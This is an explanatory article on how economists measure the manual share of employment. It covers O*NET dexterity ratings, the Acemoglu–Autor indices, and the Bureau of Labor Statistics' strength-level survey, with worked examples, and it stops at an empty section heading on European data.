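# Measuring how much employment is manual work, and which occupations hold most of it

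## How the measure works and the terms it uses

Measures of manual work estimate how much of a country's employment consists of physical tasks, such as loading trucks, wiring buildings or lifting patients. Because nobody can observe every task in an economy, economists take a list of occupations, work out how manual each one is, and weight the results by the number of people employed in each. They use these estimates to study wages and to judge which jobs machines might change or take over.

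The method depends on distinguishing a job from the tasks it contains. A task is a unit of work activity that produces something, such as loading a truck or writing a report. An occupation is a category of similar jobs, which Autor (2013) describes in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* as a bundle of tasks. He also distinguishes tasks from skills, which are a worker's capabilities for performing tasks. For example, a roofer uses the skill of balance in the task of laying shingles.

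Older economic models treated labour and machinery as two inputs with fixed roles, rather than dividing work into bundles of tasks. In those models, new technology made one kind of worker or another more productive. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) illustrates the alternative with a smartphone. Somebody has to design it, make the chip, battery and camera, assemble the parts, manage the inventory, and ship and sell the finished phone. Each task goes to a group of workers or to a machine. Assembly, for example, could go to craft workers, low-skill workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots.

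A machine usually takes over some of an occupation's tasks. Autor gives the example of airports, where check-in kiosks took over handing out boarding passes and assigning seats, while computers helped gate agents find alternative flights quickly. The occupation survived, but its mix of tasks changed. Whether a machine takes over a task depends on cost as well as engineering. Autor notes that Nissan used robots heavily to build cars in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where labour was cheap. The same task can therefore be manual work in one country and machine work in another, which is a reason for caution when researchers apply American task data elsewhere.

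### The data sources

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where researchers combine three official sources. One is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), the Department of Labor's database of what occupations involve. It profiles more than 900 occupations and holds more than 19,000 task statements, each a short description of one activity. Separate files cover tasks, abilities, general work activities and working conditions, and a measure of manual work can start from any of these.

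The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification* (SOC) is the official list of occupations. Federal agencies use it to place every worker in one of 867 detailed occupations, which combine into 23 major groups. The Bureau classifies occupations by the work people perform and, in some cases, by the skills or training they need. Each occupation appears only once in the list.

The head counts come from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers. The May 2025 estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) draw on a sample of about 1.1 million establishments and cover 155.5 million jobs in about 830 occupations. They leave out the self-employed, household workers and most of farming. The three lists have different totals and do not match line for line, so researchers need a crosswalk, a table that matches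 the codes of one classification to those of another.

### The formula

The basic calculation is a weighted average:

M = Σᵢ (Eᵢ × mᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ Eᵢ

Here i is an occupation and Eᵢ is the number of people employed in it. The occupation's manual share, mᵢ, is the fraction of its working time (or of its tasks) that is manual, between 0 and 1. The sign Σᵢ means "add up over all occupations", so the divisor is total employment. M is the aggregate manual share.

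The manual share of a single occupation comes from a similar sum, this time over tasks:

mᵢ = Σₖ (wᵢₖ × aₖ)

The task weight wᵢₖ is the share of occupation i's work that goes to task k, and the weights within an occupation add up to one. The label aₖ is 1 if task k is manual and 0 otherwise. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, use this form for any label or score that a researcher can attach to a task, and compare the weights to budget shares. If people in an occupation spend 20% of their time loading goods, 10% cleaning equipment and the rest at a desk, the occupation's manual share is 30%.

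An invented economy with three occupations and 10 million workers shows what the formula does.

| Occupation | Workers | Manual share | Manual work, in full workers | Part of all manual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 million | 30% | 1.2 million | 48% |
| B | 1 million | 80% | 0.8 million | 32% |
| C | 5 million | 10% | 0.5 million | 20% |
| All | 10 million | 25% | 2.5 million | 100% |

The fourth column is each occupation's number of workers multiplied by its manual share. Occupation A has as much manual work as 1.2 million people would do if they did nothing else. The column adds up to 2.5 million, and dividing that total by the 10 million workers gives an aggregate manual share of 25%.

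That figure measures how much of the work is manual. The share of people with a mostly manual job is 10%, because only B is more than half manual. This second figure depends on the cutoff. If the cutoff were 25% instead of 50%, A would count too, and the figure would rise to half of all workers. The 50% cutoff also leaves out the manual work done in occupations below it, which is 68% of all manual work in this economy.

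A third kind of answer is a ranked list of occupations, and the choice of ranking depends on the purpose. Ranking by intensity orders occupations by manual share and puts B first. Ranking by volume orders them by manual share multiplied by employment and puts A first. C has the lowest manual share of the three but still holds a fifth of all the manual work because it employs so many people. A physiotherapist studying worn-out joints would probably want the ranking by intensity, since it shows whose working day is most physical. A company deciding which physical tasks are common enough to justify designing a machine would use the ranking by volume.

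All of these figures give every worker in an occupation the same manual share. Autor points out that tasks differ among people with the same job title, so an occupation's share is at best a rough approximation of what individuals do.

### Routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual

The usual task categories come from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which Acemoglu and colleagues credit as the first paper to use the task framework to analyze inequality systematically. Autor, Levy and Murnane wanted to explain why the use of college-educated workers grew as computers spread. They divided tasks into manual and cognitive, with cognitive tasks including both analytic work, such as calculation, and interactive work, such as managing people. They also divided tasks into routine and non-routine, defining a task as routine if a machine can do it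 by following explicit programmed rules.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: examples | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others |
| Cognitive: effect of computers predicted in 2003 | Substantial replacement of workers | Strong help to workers |
| Manual: examples | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Janitorial work, truck driving |
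| Manual: effect of computers predicted in 2003 | Substantial replacement of workers | Limited effect either way |

"Routine" is easily misread, because it refers to how easily a machine could do a task, not how repetitive the task is for a worker. Mopping floors is repetitive for a janitor, but a machine that mops has to recognise what is in the room and move around it. Autor learned how much the two meanings differ when he and Michael Handel surveyed American workers about short, repetitive tasks. People in food service, cleaning and security reported about as much of this work as clerical workers did, and transport workers reported substantially more. He concluded that it would be better to ask workers which concrete tasks they do and let outside experts decide which tasks are routine.

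The boundary between routine and non-routine tasks has also moved. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of non-routine tasks, because nobody could write down the rules for them. Computers now read handwriting and driverless cars carry passengers in some cities, mostly using systems that engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. So non-routine tasks are no longer necessarily safe from automation, and they may never have been. Autor and colleagues also noted that engineers can often automate a manual task that seems to need sight and judgement if they control the surroundings tightly enough, as on an assembly line.

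They measured the categories using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET, in which government examiners had rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations after observing workplaces. They used finger dexterity as a proxy for routine manual work. The examples in the examiners' handbook include packing eggs and fruit, sewing fasteners onto articles and attaching hands to watch faces. They used coordination of eye, hand and foot as the proxy for non-routine manual work, with examples that range from tending a machine that crimps eyelets, through driving a bus and piloting an airliner, up to gymnastics.

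These ratings are loose substitutes. Surgery needs very fine finger movements but is hardly routine, so a measure of this kind could misclassify surgeons. Neither rating measures strength, which many people think of first when they hear "manual work".

The 2003 figures also illustrate the difference between a manual share and a manual score, which is an index of how manual an occupation is compared with others. Autor and colleagues converted their ratings into percentiles of the 1960 ranking of jobs, so that the average for each kind of task in 1960 was 50. By 1998 the average for non-routine manual tasks had fallen to 41.3, while the average for routine manual tasks had risen and then fallen to 49.2. The drop to 41.3 means that employment had shifted towards jobs that ranked lower on the non-routine manual scale in 1960, not that 41.3% of American work was non-routine and manual. Shares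 of a working day must add up to 100%, but the scores have no fixed total, and the average across all five measures rose from 50 to 52.5 between 1960 and 1980.

### Four things that "manual" may mean

A manual task is one that a person does mainly by moving, handling or operating physical things with the body. Studies differ in whether they identify manual work by strength, dexterity, the operation of machines or vehicles, or the need to be physically present. The entries below show how the classification of four familiar occupations changes with the criterion used. They are rough judgements about typical jobs.

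| | Strength | Dexterity | Operating machines or vehicles | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Often: lifting and turning patients | High: injections, dressings | Some: pumps and monitors | Nearly always |
| Truck driver | Depends on who loads the truck | Modest | Most of the day | Always |
| Surgeon | Little | Very high | Some, and more with surgical robots | Nearly always |
| Cashier | Little, apart from heavy shopping | Some: scanning, bagging, handling coins | A till and scanner | At any staffed checkout |

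A measure of strength includes nurses and perhaps truck drivers. A measure of dexterity ranks surgeons at the top and truck drivers near the bottom, while a measure of operating vehicles does the reverse. A measure of physical presence includes all of these workers, along with judges and receptionists, who handle very little. Physical presence is useful for some purposes, such as working out who can do their job from home, but it is a poor test of manual work because someone like a door guard has to be there yet may touch nothing all night.

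Cashiers are the hardest occupation to classify. Autor and colleagues mention them alongside bookkeepers and telephone operators as people who handle repetitive information, and adding up prices and giving change fits that description. But supermarket cashiers also spend their shifts passing goods across a scanner. Whether the job is manual depends on which tasks one considers, and a single label for the occupation cannot record both kinds of task.

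A dexterity rating measures how much dexterity the work demands, but not how many hours the work takes. Suppose a surgeon operates two days a week and spends the other three seeing patients and writing notes. The surgeon's manual share is then about 40%, which may be well below the cashier's, even though the surgeon's dexterity rating is far higher.

Decisions like these can change national totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.4 million registered nurses in May 2025, about 2.2% of all the jobs in its survey. In a study that labels each occupation as either manual or not manual, reclassifying registered nurses would change the manual share of employment by more than two percentage points.

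### The order of the choices

Anyone who builds such a measure has to make five choices, and the early ones limit the later ones.

1. The data come first. Autor describes three options: grouping occupations by their titles, attaching descriptions such as O*NET's to each occupation, or asking workers what they do. Titles are simple to use, but they separate truck drivers from food service workers, who in his view have much non-routine manual work in common. O*NET avoids that problem and creates another, since it had about 400 rating scales when he wrote and researchers could pick among them. He was "at best only moderately comfortable" with the result. Surveys of workers capture differences within an occupation, provided that the questions mean the same thing to the people who answer them.

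2. Next comes the definition of "manual": which of the four meanings to adopt, and whether to keep routine and non-routine work apart. Some researchers add further categories. Bouquet and Sheffi, for instance, separate interpersonal tasks from both manual and cognitive ones.

3. Then the tasks within each occupation need weights. If three of an occupation's ten tasks are manual, counting every task equally gives a manual share of 30%. If those three tasks fill half the week, the share of working time is 50%. O*NET records how often people do a task but, as Bouquet and Sheffi note, it has no information on how long each occurrence takes, so weights by time always involve an assumption.

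4. The employment counts can be numbers of people, hours or wages. Autor and colleagues weighted by hours. In the invented economy above, if everyone in occupation B worked half-time and everyone else full-time, weighting by hours would lower the aggregate share from 25% to about 22%. Coverage matters here too, because the farm and household workers missing from OEWS do a good deal of physical work.

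5. Last is the form of the result: an aggregate share, a ranking by intensity or by volume, the percentage of workers above a cutoff, or an average score. By this point some of these may be out of reach. A researcher who began with dexterity ratings can rank occupations and follow the average over time, but cannot turn the ratings into a percentage of working time without information about hours that the ratings do not contain.

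## Dexterity and physical ratings in task databases

Many measures of manual work start from a government database of occupations, each rated on a long list of traits. Researchers pick the ratings that seem to capture physical work and combine them into a score. The United States has had two such databases: the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Department of Labor last revised in 1991, and its successor, O*NET. Economists still rely heavily on O*NET. In *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data, though several of those used its task statements instead of its ratings.

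### Two variables from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The Department of Labor published the first *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939 to help public employment offices place people in jobs. By the 1977 edition, examiners were rating occupations on 44 dimensions, from training time to physical demands. None of the 44 directly measured routine or non-routine work, so Autor and colleagues used finger dexterity and eye-hand-foot coordination as proxies in their 2003 paper.

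They also tested whether the choice of variable mattered by combining finger dexterity with three related ratings, including manual dexterity and motor coordination, using a statistical method that finds what the ratings have in common. Both the combined measure and finger dexterity alone showed routine manual work declining within industries in the 1980s and 1990s. In the 1990s the decline was 3.5 centiles a decade with finger dexterity alone and 5.1 with the combined measure, where a centile is one step in the 1960 ranking of jobs. For the 1970s, finger dexterity alone showed a rise of 0.8 centiles, while the combined measure showed a fall of 0.6.

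The choice between finger dexterity and coordination has a larger effect when researchers compare men and women. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) extended the 2003 series to 2009. In 2009, women averaged 55.6 centiles on finger dexterity and men 36.2, while men averaged 52.6 on eye-hand-foot coordination and women 29.1. Sewing, packing and keyboard work probably explain much of women's lead on finger dexterity, and driving and construction probably explain much of men's lead on coordination. Using only one of these variables would give a misleading answer about which sex does more manual work.

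Small movements in these series deserve caution too. Autor and Price report that non-routine manual work, after declining for decades, rose modestly from 42.5 centiles in 2000 to 43.1 in 2009. But their figure for 1990 is 43.0, while the 2003 paper had 41.8. Changes to the occupation codes and data sources therefore moved the 1990 figure by 1.2 centiles, twice the reported rise.

Ratings also go out of date. Most of the 2003 analysis used each occupation's 1977 ratings throughout, so the averages could change only when people moved between occupations. By this measure, routine manual work fell by 2.8 centiles a decade between 1980 and 1998. When Autor and colleagues added the changes that examiners had recorded within occupations by 1991, the fall shrank to 2.1 centiles. This adjustment was cautious, because they assumed that an occupation had not changed if the examiners had not revised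 its entry.

### Physical ratings in O*NET

O*NET has three kinds of rating that cover physical work. An ability is a lasting attribute of a person that affects how well they perform, such as finger dexterity. A work activity is a broad category of what people do on the job, such as handling and moving objects. Work context covers the conditions of the job, including how much time people spend using their hands.

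| Kind of rating | Examples with manual content | Who gives the ratings | Scale | Occupations renewed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, arm-hand steadiness, static strength, trunk strength | Trained analysts | Importance (1–5) and level (0–7) | 157 |
| Work activities | Handling and moving objects, controlling machines and processes, operating vehicles | Job holders and occupational experts | Importance (1–5) and level (0–7) | 177 |
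| Work context | Time using the hands, time making repetitive motions, pace set by equipment | Job holders and occupational experts | One scale (1–5) | 177 |

For each occupation, eight analysts rate all 52 abilities, and O*NET publishes the mean of their ratings. The analysts can compare hundreds of occupations, but they work from written materials and may never have done the job. Job holders, who rate work context, know the work firsthand but have less to compare it with. A measure that combines abilities with work context therefore mixes two kinds of judgement, and a difference between two occupations may partly reflect who gave the ratings.

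The dexterity ratings are closely related. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Abilities* groups finger dexterity with arm-hand steadiness, the ability to keep the hand and arm steady while moving the arm or holding it in place. Manual dexterity is the ability to quickly move the whole hand, or both hands, to grasp and assemble objects. Singulariki's *Manual Dexterity*, a page in an online encyclopedia of work built from O*NET data, lists 368 occupations out of 894 in which manual dexterity scores at least 3 for importance. Finger dexterity is also important in 316 of them, but static strength, which people use to lift, push and carry, is important in only 159, so a measure that required both manual dexterity and static strength would exclude more than half of the 368.

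O*NET updates its ratings in batches. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the program has data from job holders and experts for 912 occupations, and release 31.0 in August 2026 added new ability ratings for 157 of them. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that release 30.0 updated abilities for only 78. Updating all 912 would take about six rounds at 157 per release, or twelve at 78. Each release therefore contains ratings of very different ages. The files give a date for every rating, and a researcher who finds that average dexterity fell between two releases should first check which occupations had new ratings.

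### Importance, level and anchors

Importance is how much an ability matters to the job, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). Level is how much of the ability the job requires, from 0 to 7. A data entry keyer has a high importance rating for finger dexterity but a much lower level rating, because typing numbers into a database depends heavily on the fingers without requiring exceptional dexterity.

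A number such as 4 on the level scale means little on its own, so O*NET supplies anchors, which are example activities that mark points along the scale. Each ability has its own. In release 24.0, O*NET used these:

| Ability | Low anchor | Middle anchor | High anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger dexterity | Putting coins in a parking meter (2) | Attaching small knobs to stereo equipment on an assembly line (4) | Assembling the inside of a small wristwatch (6) |
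| Manual dexterity | Screwing in a light bulb (1) | Packing oranges in crates as fast as possible (4) | Performing open heart surgery (7) |
| Arm-hand steadiness | Lighting a candle (2) | Threading a needle (4) | Cutting facets in a diamond (6) |

*O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates* (Crawford, Reeder and colleagues, 2021) describes a project to modernise the anchors for abilities and skills. The older examples still help a reader picture the scale, but analysts do not seem to treat them as fixed points. In Singulariki's *Finger Dexterity*, which uses release 30.3 of May 2026, watch and clock repairers have a level of 4.9 and timing device assemblers have 4.8. Both are more than a point below the old anchor for assembling a watch. The newer anchors may explain part of the gap, and averaging probably explains some of it too, because a mean of eight ratings reaches the end of a scale only if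 nearly all the raters choose an extreme value.

General dentists make a useful worked example because they have the highest importance rating of any occupation for finger dexterity. Their importance is 4.3 and their level is 4.8. A researcher could do any of the following:

- Use importance alone. The score is 4.3.
- Use level alone. The score is 4.8.
- Multiply them. The score is 4.3 × 4.8 = 20.6, out of a possible 35.
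- Put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and then multiply. Importance becomes (4.3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.83 and level becomes 4.8 ÷ 7 = 0.69, for a score of 0.57.

Data entry keyers score 3.8 on importance and 3.0 on level. Dentists therefore score 13% higher on importance, 60% higher on level, 81% higher on the simple product and 89% higher on the rescaled product. These percentages depend on where each scale starts and how the researcher combines the two, so none of them measures how much more dexterity dentistry requires.

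The choice affects the order of occupations as well as the gaps between them. Here are four occupations with their ratings for manual dexterity, using the same release:

| Occupation | Importance | Level | Importance × level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 3.9 | 5.3 | 20.7 |
| General dentists | 3.9 | 4.6 | 17.9 |
| Millwrights, who install and repair industrial machinery | 4.1 | 4.0 | 16.4 |
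| Construction labourers | 3.9 | 3.8 | 14.8 |

Millwrights rank first by importance, and the other three occupations tie. Surgeons rank first by level and by the product of importance and level. Importance is the more natural choice for a study of which jobs depend on the hands. Level suits a study of how skilled a machine would have to be to do the work. The product is highest for occupations that score well on both, but it is hard to explain what it measures.

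Importance ratings are also coarser than they look, because each is the mean of whole numbers chosen by eight analysts and can only move in steps of one eighth. Many occupations therefore tie. Twenty of the forty occupations at the top of the manual dexterity list are rated 3.9, including dentists, tree trimmers and hairdressers. Millwrights are two steps above dentists, a gap that would disappear if two of the eight analysts had rated dentists one point higher.

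### The Acemoglu and Autor indices

Few researchers rely on a single rating. In 2011, Acemoglu and Autor published a method that selects several O*NET ratings and combines them into one index for routine manual work and another for non-routine manual work.

| Index | Item | Kind of rating |
|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | Pace determined by the speed of equipment | Work context |
| Routine manual | Controlling machines and processes | Work activity |
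| Routine manual | Time spent making repetitive motions | Work context |
| Non-routine manual | Operating vehicles, mechanised devices or equipment | Work activity |
| Non-routine manual | Time spent using the hands to handle or control objects and tools | Work context |
| Non-routine manual | Manual dexterity | Ability |
| Non-routine manual | Spatial orientation | Ability |

The calculation then has three steps.

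1. Standardise each item. From each occupation's rating, subtract the mean across all workers, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from that mean: z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation. Every item now has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Acemoglu and Autor weight occupations by employment here, using the federal employer survey for 2005 to 2007, so that a large occupation affects the mean more than a small one.

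2. Add up the standardised items in each index. Some later researchers average them instead. Because of the next step, it makes no difference which they do.

3. Standardise the total, so that the finished index also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Hairdressers have the maximum rating, 5.00, on the item for using the hands. If the mean across workers were 3.3 and the standard deviation 1.0 (both invented for the example), their standardised score would be (5.0 − 3.3) ÷ 1.0 = 1.7. Their scores for driving and operating equipment would presumably be well below zero, which would lower their total. Standardising stops an item with widely spread ratings from dominating the others, but it also gives every item the same weight, whether or not they matter equally.

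The 2003 paper used finger dexterity to measure routine work. In this list, manual dexterity counts towards non-routine work, and finger dexterity appears in neither index. Spatial orientation, the ability to know where one is in relation to one's surroundings, is probably included because drivers need it, though O*NET classes it as a cognitive ability. The list includes no rating for strength. Handling and moving objects, perhaps the most obviously manual activity in the database, appears only in a separate index of how easily a job could move abroad, where a higher rating makes the job count as harder to move.

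The table gives Acemoglu and Autor's average index scores for four broad groups of workers, based on the 1979 workforce. The last row gives the old *Dictionary* rating of eye-hand-foot coordination for comparison.

| Index | Professional, managerial and technical | Clerical and sales | Production and operators | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET routine manual | −0.88 | −0.47 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
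| O*NET non-routine manual | −0.81 | −0.58 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| *Dictionary* non-routine manual | −0.25 | −0.77 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

At this level of detail, the two O*NET indices give almost the same results. Production workers score highest on both by a wide margin, and service workers score close to average. Yet when Acemoglu and Autor sort workers by job title elsewhere in the same study, they classify service occupations as non-routine manual and production occupations as routine manual. The *Dictionary* rating fits that division somewhat better, although production workers score highest there too. A reported trend in "non-routine manual work" could therefore describe mostly cleaners and care workers or mostly machine operators, depending on whether the study used job titles or ratings.

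### Why a score is not a share

An index of this kind does not measure what percentage of work is manual. The researcher subtracted the mean, so an occupation that scores zero is as manual as the average job, however manual that is. A score of 2 does not mean that an occupation is twice as manual as one with a score of 1, and an occupation with a negative score can still involve manual work.

Two invented economies make the problem concrete. Each has two occupations of equal size.

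| | Manual share, first occupation | Manual share, second occupation | Aggregate manual share | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy X | 5% | 15% | 10% | −1 and 1 |
| Economy Y | 50% | 90% | 70% | −1 and 1 |

People in Y spend seven times as much of their working time on manual tasks as people in X, but their standardised scores are identical. Standardising removes both the average amount of manual work and the size of the differences between occupations, and nobody can recover them from the index. A researcher following a trend therefore has to use one base year's mean and standard deviation for every year. Standardising each year separately would make every year's average zero, even if half the country's physical work had disappeared.

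A cutoff can turn the ratings into a percentage. Singulariki counts workers in occupations where dexterity is rated at least 3 for importance, which gives 22.4% of American workers for finger dexterity and 32.1% for manual dexterity. Any such cutoff measures the share of workers, not of working time. The two abilities are similar, but their figures differ by about ten points, so neither is a reliable measure of the size of the manual workforce.

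The item on time spent using the hands comes closest to measuring a share of time, since its answers run from "never" through "about half the time" to "continually or almost continually". But the mean of those answers is not a percentage of time. A mean of 3.5 could come from an occupation in which everyone uses their hands for a little over half the day, or from one in which half the workers do so continually and the other half rarely.

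Workers may also differ in what they count as using their hands. In Singulariki's *Spend Time Using Your Hands to Handle, Control, or Feel Objects, Tools*, cashiers and technical writers both have a mean of 3.5, and credit counsellors have 3.6. Presumably many of the writers and counsellors were thinking of a keyboard and mouse. Lawyers, who also type a good deal, have the lowest mean of all, at 1.18. If some office workers count a keyboard as a tool and others do not, the differences between their occupations partly reflect how they read the question.

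### Dentists at the top, and the trouble with averages

Dentists rank first for the importance of finger dexterity, and oral surgeons have the highest level rating among the forty occupations at the top of that list. These ratings are reasonable, because a slip of the fingers in either job can injure a patient. But few people would call a dentist or a surgeon a manual worker, so researchers make a mistake when they use dexterity as a stand-in for something else. In a study of low-paid physical jobs, for example, it places some of the best-paid people in the country nearer the manual end of the scale.

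Adding another rating does not necessarily solve this. Dental hygienists have the maximum of 5.00 for time spent using the hands, so adding that item would probably do little to move dental work down a ranking. Adding strength would lower dentists, but it would also lower watch repairers and hand sewers, whom most people would want to keep high in a ranking of manual work. The choice depends on the purpose, since someone designing a robot hand has good reason to leave dentists at the top, while strength is the better starting point for a study of worn-out backs.

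A more technical objection applies to nearly all of these measures. Importance ratings are ordinal, so "extremely important" is more than "very important" by an unknown amount, but taking a mean treats the steps between ratings as equal. Suppose four of eight analysts give occupation P a 3 and the other four give it a 5, for a mean of 4.0. Seven analysts give occupation Q a 4 and one gives it a 5, for a mean of 4.125, so Q ranks higher. If the step from 4 to 5 is really three times as large as the others, "extremely important" should count as 7. The same answers then give means of 5.0 for P and 4.375 for Q, so P ranks higher.

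The level scale has the same weakness. Its anchors place attaching knobs to a stereo two points above putting coins in a parking meter, and assembling a wristwatch two points above that, but there is no reason to think the second step takes only as much extra skill as the first. Standardising the scale does not help, because it changes the units but leaves the spacing between points just as uneven.

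This difficulty is why Autor and colleagues used 1960 percentiles instead of the *Dictionary*'s own ratings. Percentiles depend only on the order of jobs, so stretching one part of the original scale does not affect them. But averaging them still treats a move from the 10th to the 20th percentile as equal to a move from the 80th to the 90th, which may involve a very different change in the work. A practical check is to repeat the analysis with several plausible spacings. Large contrasts, such as the one between lawyers and electricians in the use of their hands, should remain, but the order of dentists, tree trimmers and hairdressers in manual dexterity may well change.

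## Surveys that ask employers and workers about physical work

O*NET gives every plumber in the United States the same score for manual dexterity. Surveys can instead record the physical demands of individual jobs, such as how heavy the loads are, how often workers lift them, and how long they spend on their feet. US government staff ask employers these questions, while in the European Union interviewers asked workers, but only once, in 2022.

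### How the American survey works

The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs the Occupational Requirements Survey (ORS). Its field economists interview employers about a sample of jobs at each workplace. They ask, for example, whether workers push or pull anything that takes a significant amount of force. The survey counts only critical tasks, the activities that workers must perform to fulfil the main purpose of the job. If an accountant sometimes helps to move office furniture, the survey doesn't count it.

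The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2026) gives results for 2025, covering 148.7 million workers in private industry and in state and local government. About 12,900 of the 27,100 sampled workplaces responded and provided information on about 50,600 jobs.

For many demands, the field economists also record a duration:

| Duration | Part of the workday | In an eight-hour day |
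|---|---|---|
| Seldom | Up to 2% | Up to about 10 minutes |
| Occasionally | 2% to one third | 10 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Frequently | One third to two thirds | 2 hours 40 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Constantly | Two thirds or more | At least 5 hours 20 minutes |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics then calculates the percentage of workers in an occupation who have a given requirement:

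P = 100 × Σⱼ (wⱼ × zⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ wⱼ

Here j is a sampled job in the occupation, and the weight wⱼ is the number of workers it represents. The label zⱼ is 1 if the job has the requirement and 0 otherwise, since jobs with the same title can have different requirements. Suppose three sampled jobs for stock clerks represent 500, 300 and 200 workers, and only the first requires lifting 30 pounds. The estimated share of stock clerks who must lift 30 pounds is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

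### Strength levels

The Bureau combines weight, duration and standing into five strength levels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength levels* gives the rule, with weights in pounds (10 pounds is about 4.5 kg):

| Level | Lifted for up to a third of the day | Lifted for one to two thirds | Lifted for two thirds or more | Workers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedentary | Up to 10 | Under 1 | Nothing | 30.3% |
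| Light | 11–25 | 1–10 | Under 1 | 33.7% |
| Medium | 26–50 | 11–25 | 1–10 | 29.1% |
| Heavy | 51–100 | 26–50 | 11–25 | 6.2% |
| Very heavy | Over 100 | Over 50 | Over 25 | 0.7% |

A job is classified at the highest level that any of its lifting or carrying reaches. Someone who occasionally delivers 40-pound parcels has a medium job, but the job is heavy if the parcels weigh 60 pounds or the deliveries take more than a third of the day. Standing matters only at the bottom of the scale. A job that meets the sedentary limits on lifting counts as light if the worker stands for more than a third of the day, which is probably why 96.6% of middle school teachers have light jobs instead of sedentary ones.

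The first column of weights has no minimum duration. The Bureau's example of medium work is a veterinary assistant who lifts 30-pound bags of dog food for up to 2% of the day and could do no lifting for the other 98%; 87.3% of veterinary assistants have medium jobs. The rule is useful for deciding whether a person with a bad back could do the job, since one unavoidable lift may rule it out, but much less useful for measuring how much work is physical. The top three levels together include 36.0% of workers, whose jobs require at least medium strength, but this share is a poor guide to how much of their time they spend lifting.

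| Level | Occupations with a high percentage of workers at that level |
|---|---|
| Sedentary | Software developers (over 99.5%), accountants and auditors (99.0%) |
| Light | Restaurant hosts (96.9%), waiters (77.7%) |
| Medium | Stockers and order fillers (74.9%), construction labourers (70.8%) |
| Heavy | Butchers (68.5%), ticket agents and travel clerks (60.8%), aircraft mechanics (49.8%) |
| Very heavy | Protective service workers as a group (14.9%) |

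Ticket agents are among the heavy jobs, presumably because some of them lift luggage at airports. Police officers (34.5%) are more likely to have heavy jobs than plumbers (29.9%) or people who move freight by hand (25.2%). Officers must be able to lift or drag a person, even though they may rarely need to, so these percentages don't show that police work is more physical than plumbing.

Sampling error also makes the order uncertain. The Bureau treats two estimates as different only if the gap is more than 1.6 times its standard error. The standard errors are 6.6 points for butchers and 4.7 for ticket agents. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(6.6² + 4.7²) = 8.1 points, so the gap would have to exceed 13 points. It is 7.7, so the data are not enough to show which occupation has the larger share of heavy jobs.

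### Using the hands and standing

The survey distinguishes gross manipulation, which means grasping, holding or turning things with the whole hand, from fine manipulation, which means picking, pinching or touching with the fingers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gross and fine manipulation*, more than 99.5% of workers had jobs that required each of these in 2024. Holding a telephone or using a computer mouse counts as gross manipulation, dialling counts as fine, and writing counts as both. Asking only whether a job requires manipulation therefore does not distinguish accountants from chefs.

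Duration separates jobs much better. These figures for gross manipulation come from two different years, so only the large contrasts matter:

| Occupation | Most informative figure for gross manipulation | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 41.7% seldom | 2023 |
| Loan officers | 82.1% occasionally | 2024 |
| Nursing assistants | 84.5% frequently | 2024 |
| Barbers | 85.9% frequently | 2023 |
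| Furniture finishers | 71.0% constantly | 2023 |

Fine manipulation is harder to use because its definition changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics left out typing on ordinary keyboards in its 2023 estimates, and 40.4% of computer programmers seldom did any fine manipulation. The 2024 estimates include typing, and fewer than 0.5% of software developers fall into the "seldom" group. The difference comes mostly from the definition, since the work of writing software hardly changed in a year.

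The change can also mislead anyone who reads only one column of the results. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024), 66.4% of construction workers do fine manipulation occasionally, compared with 28.0% of office workers. Most other office workers probably do more of it, because they type for over a third of the day. The contrast is clearer for posture. Among people who install, maintain and repair equipment, 77.9% occasionally have to crouch, kneel, crawl or stoop, compared with 7.3% of office workers. For reaching overhead, the figures are 66.8% and 2.7%.

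Standing is one of the few demands for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an average percentage of the day. In 2025, American workers stood for 55.1% of the workday on average, from 2.9% for software developers to 98.9% for bakers. But standing is a poor measure of manual work. Waiters stand for 98.6% of the day and construction labourers for 89.2%, although a far larger share of the labourers have jobs that require medium strength. The Bureau counts walking, climbing and kneeling as standing, but it counts a mechanic lying on a trolley under a car as sitting. It also counts workers as sitting when they are free to choose between sitting and standing.

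For most other demands, the duration bands allow only a rough estimate of time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civilian workers* reports that in 2024, 9.5% of workers seldom reached at or below shoulder height, 47.0% did so occasionally, 13.7% frequently and fewer than 0.5% constantly. The average worker would spend about 6% of the day reaching if everyone were at the bottom of their band, and about 25% if everyone were at the top. Researchers also cannot add up the times for different demands to get a manual share, because the demands overlap, as when a cashier moves goods with one hand while entering a price with the other.

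### What European workers reported

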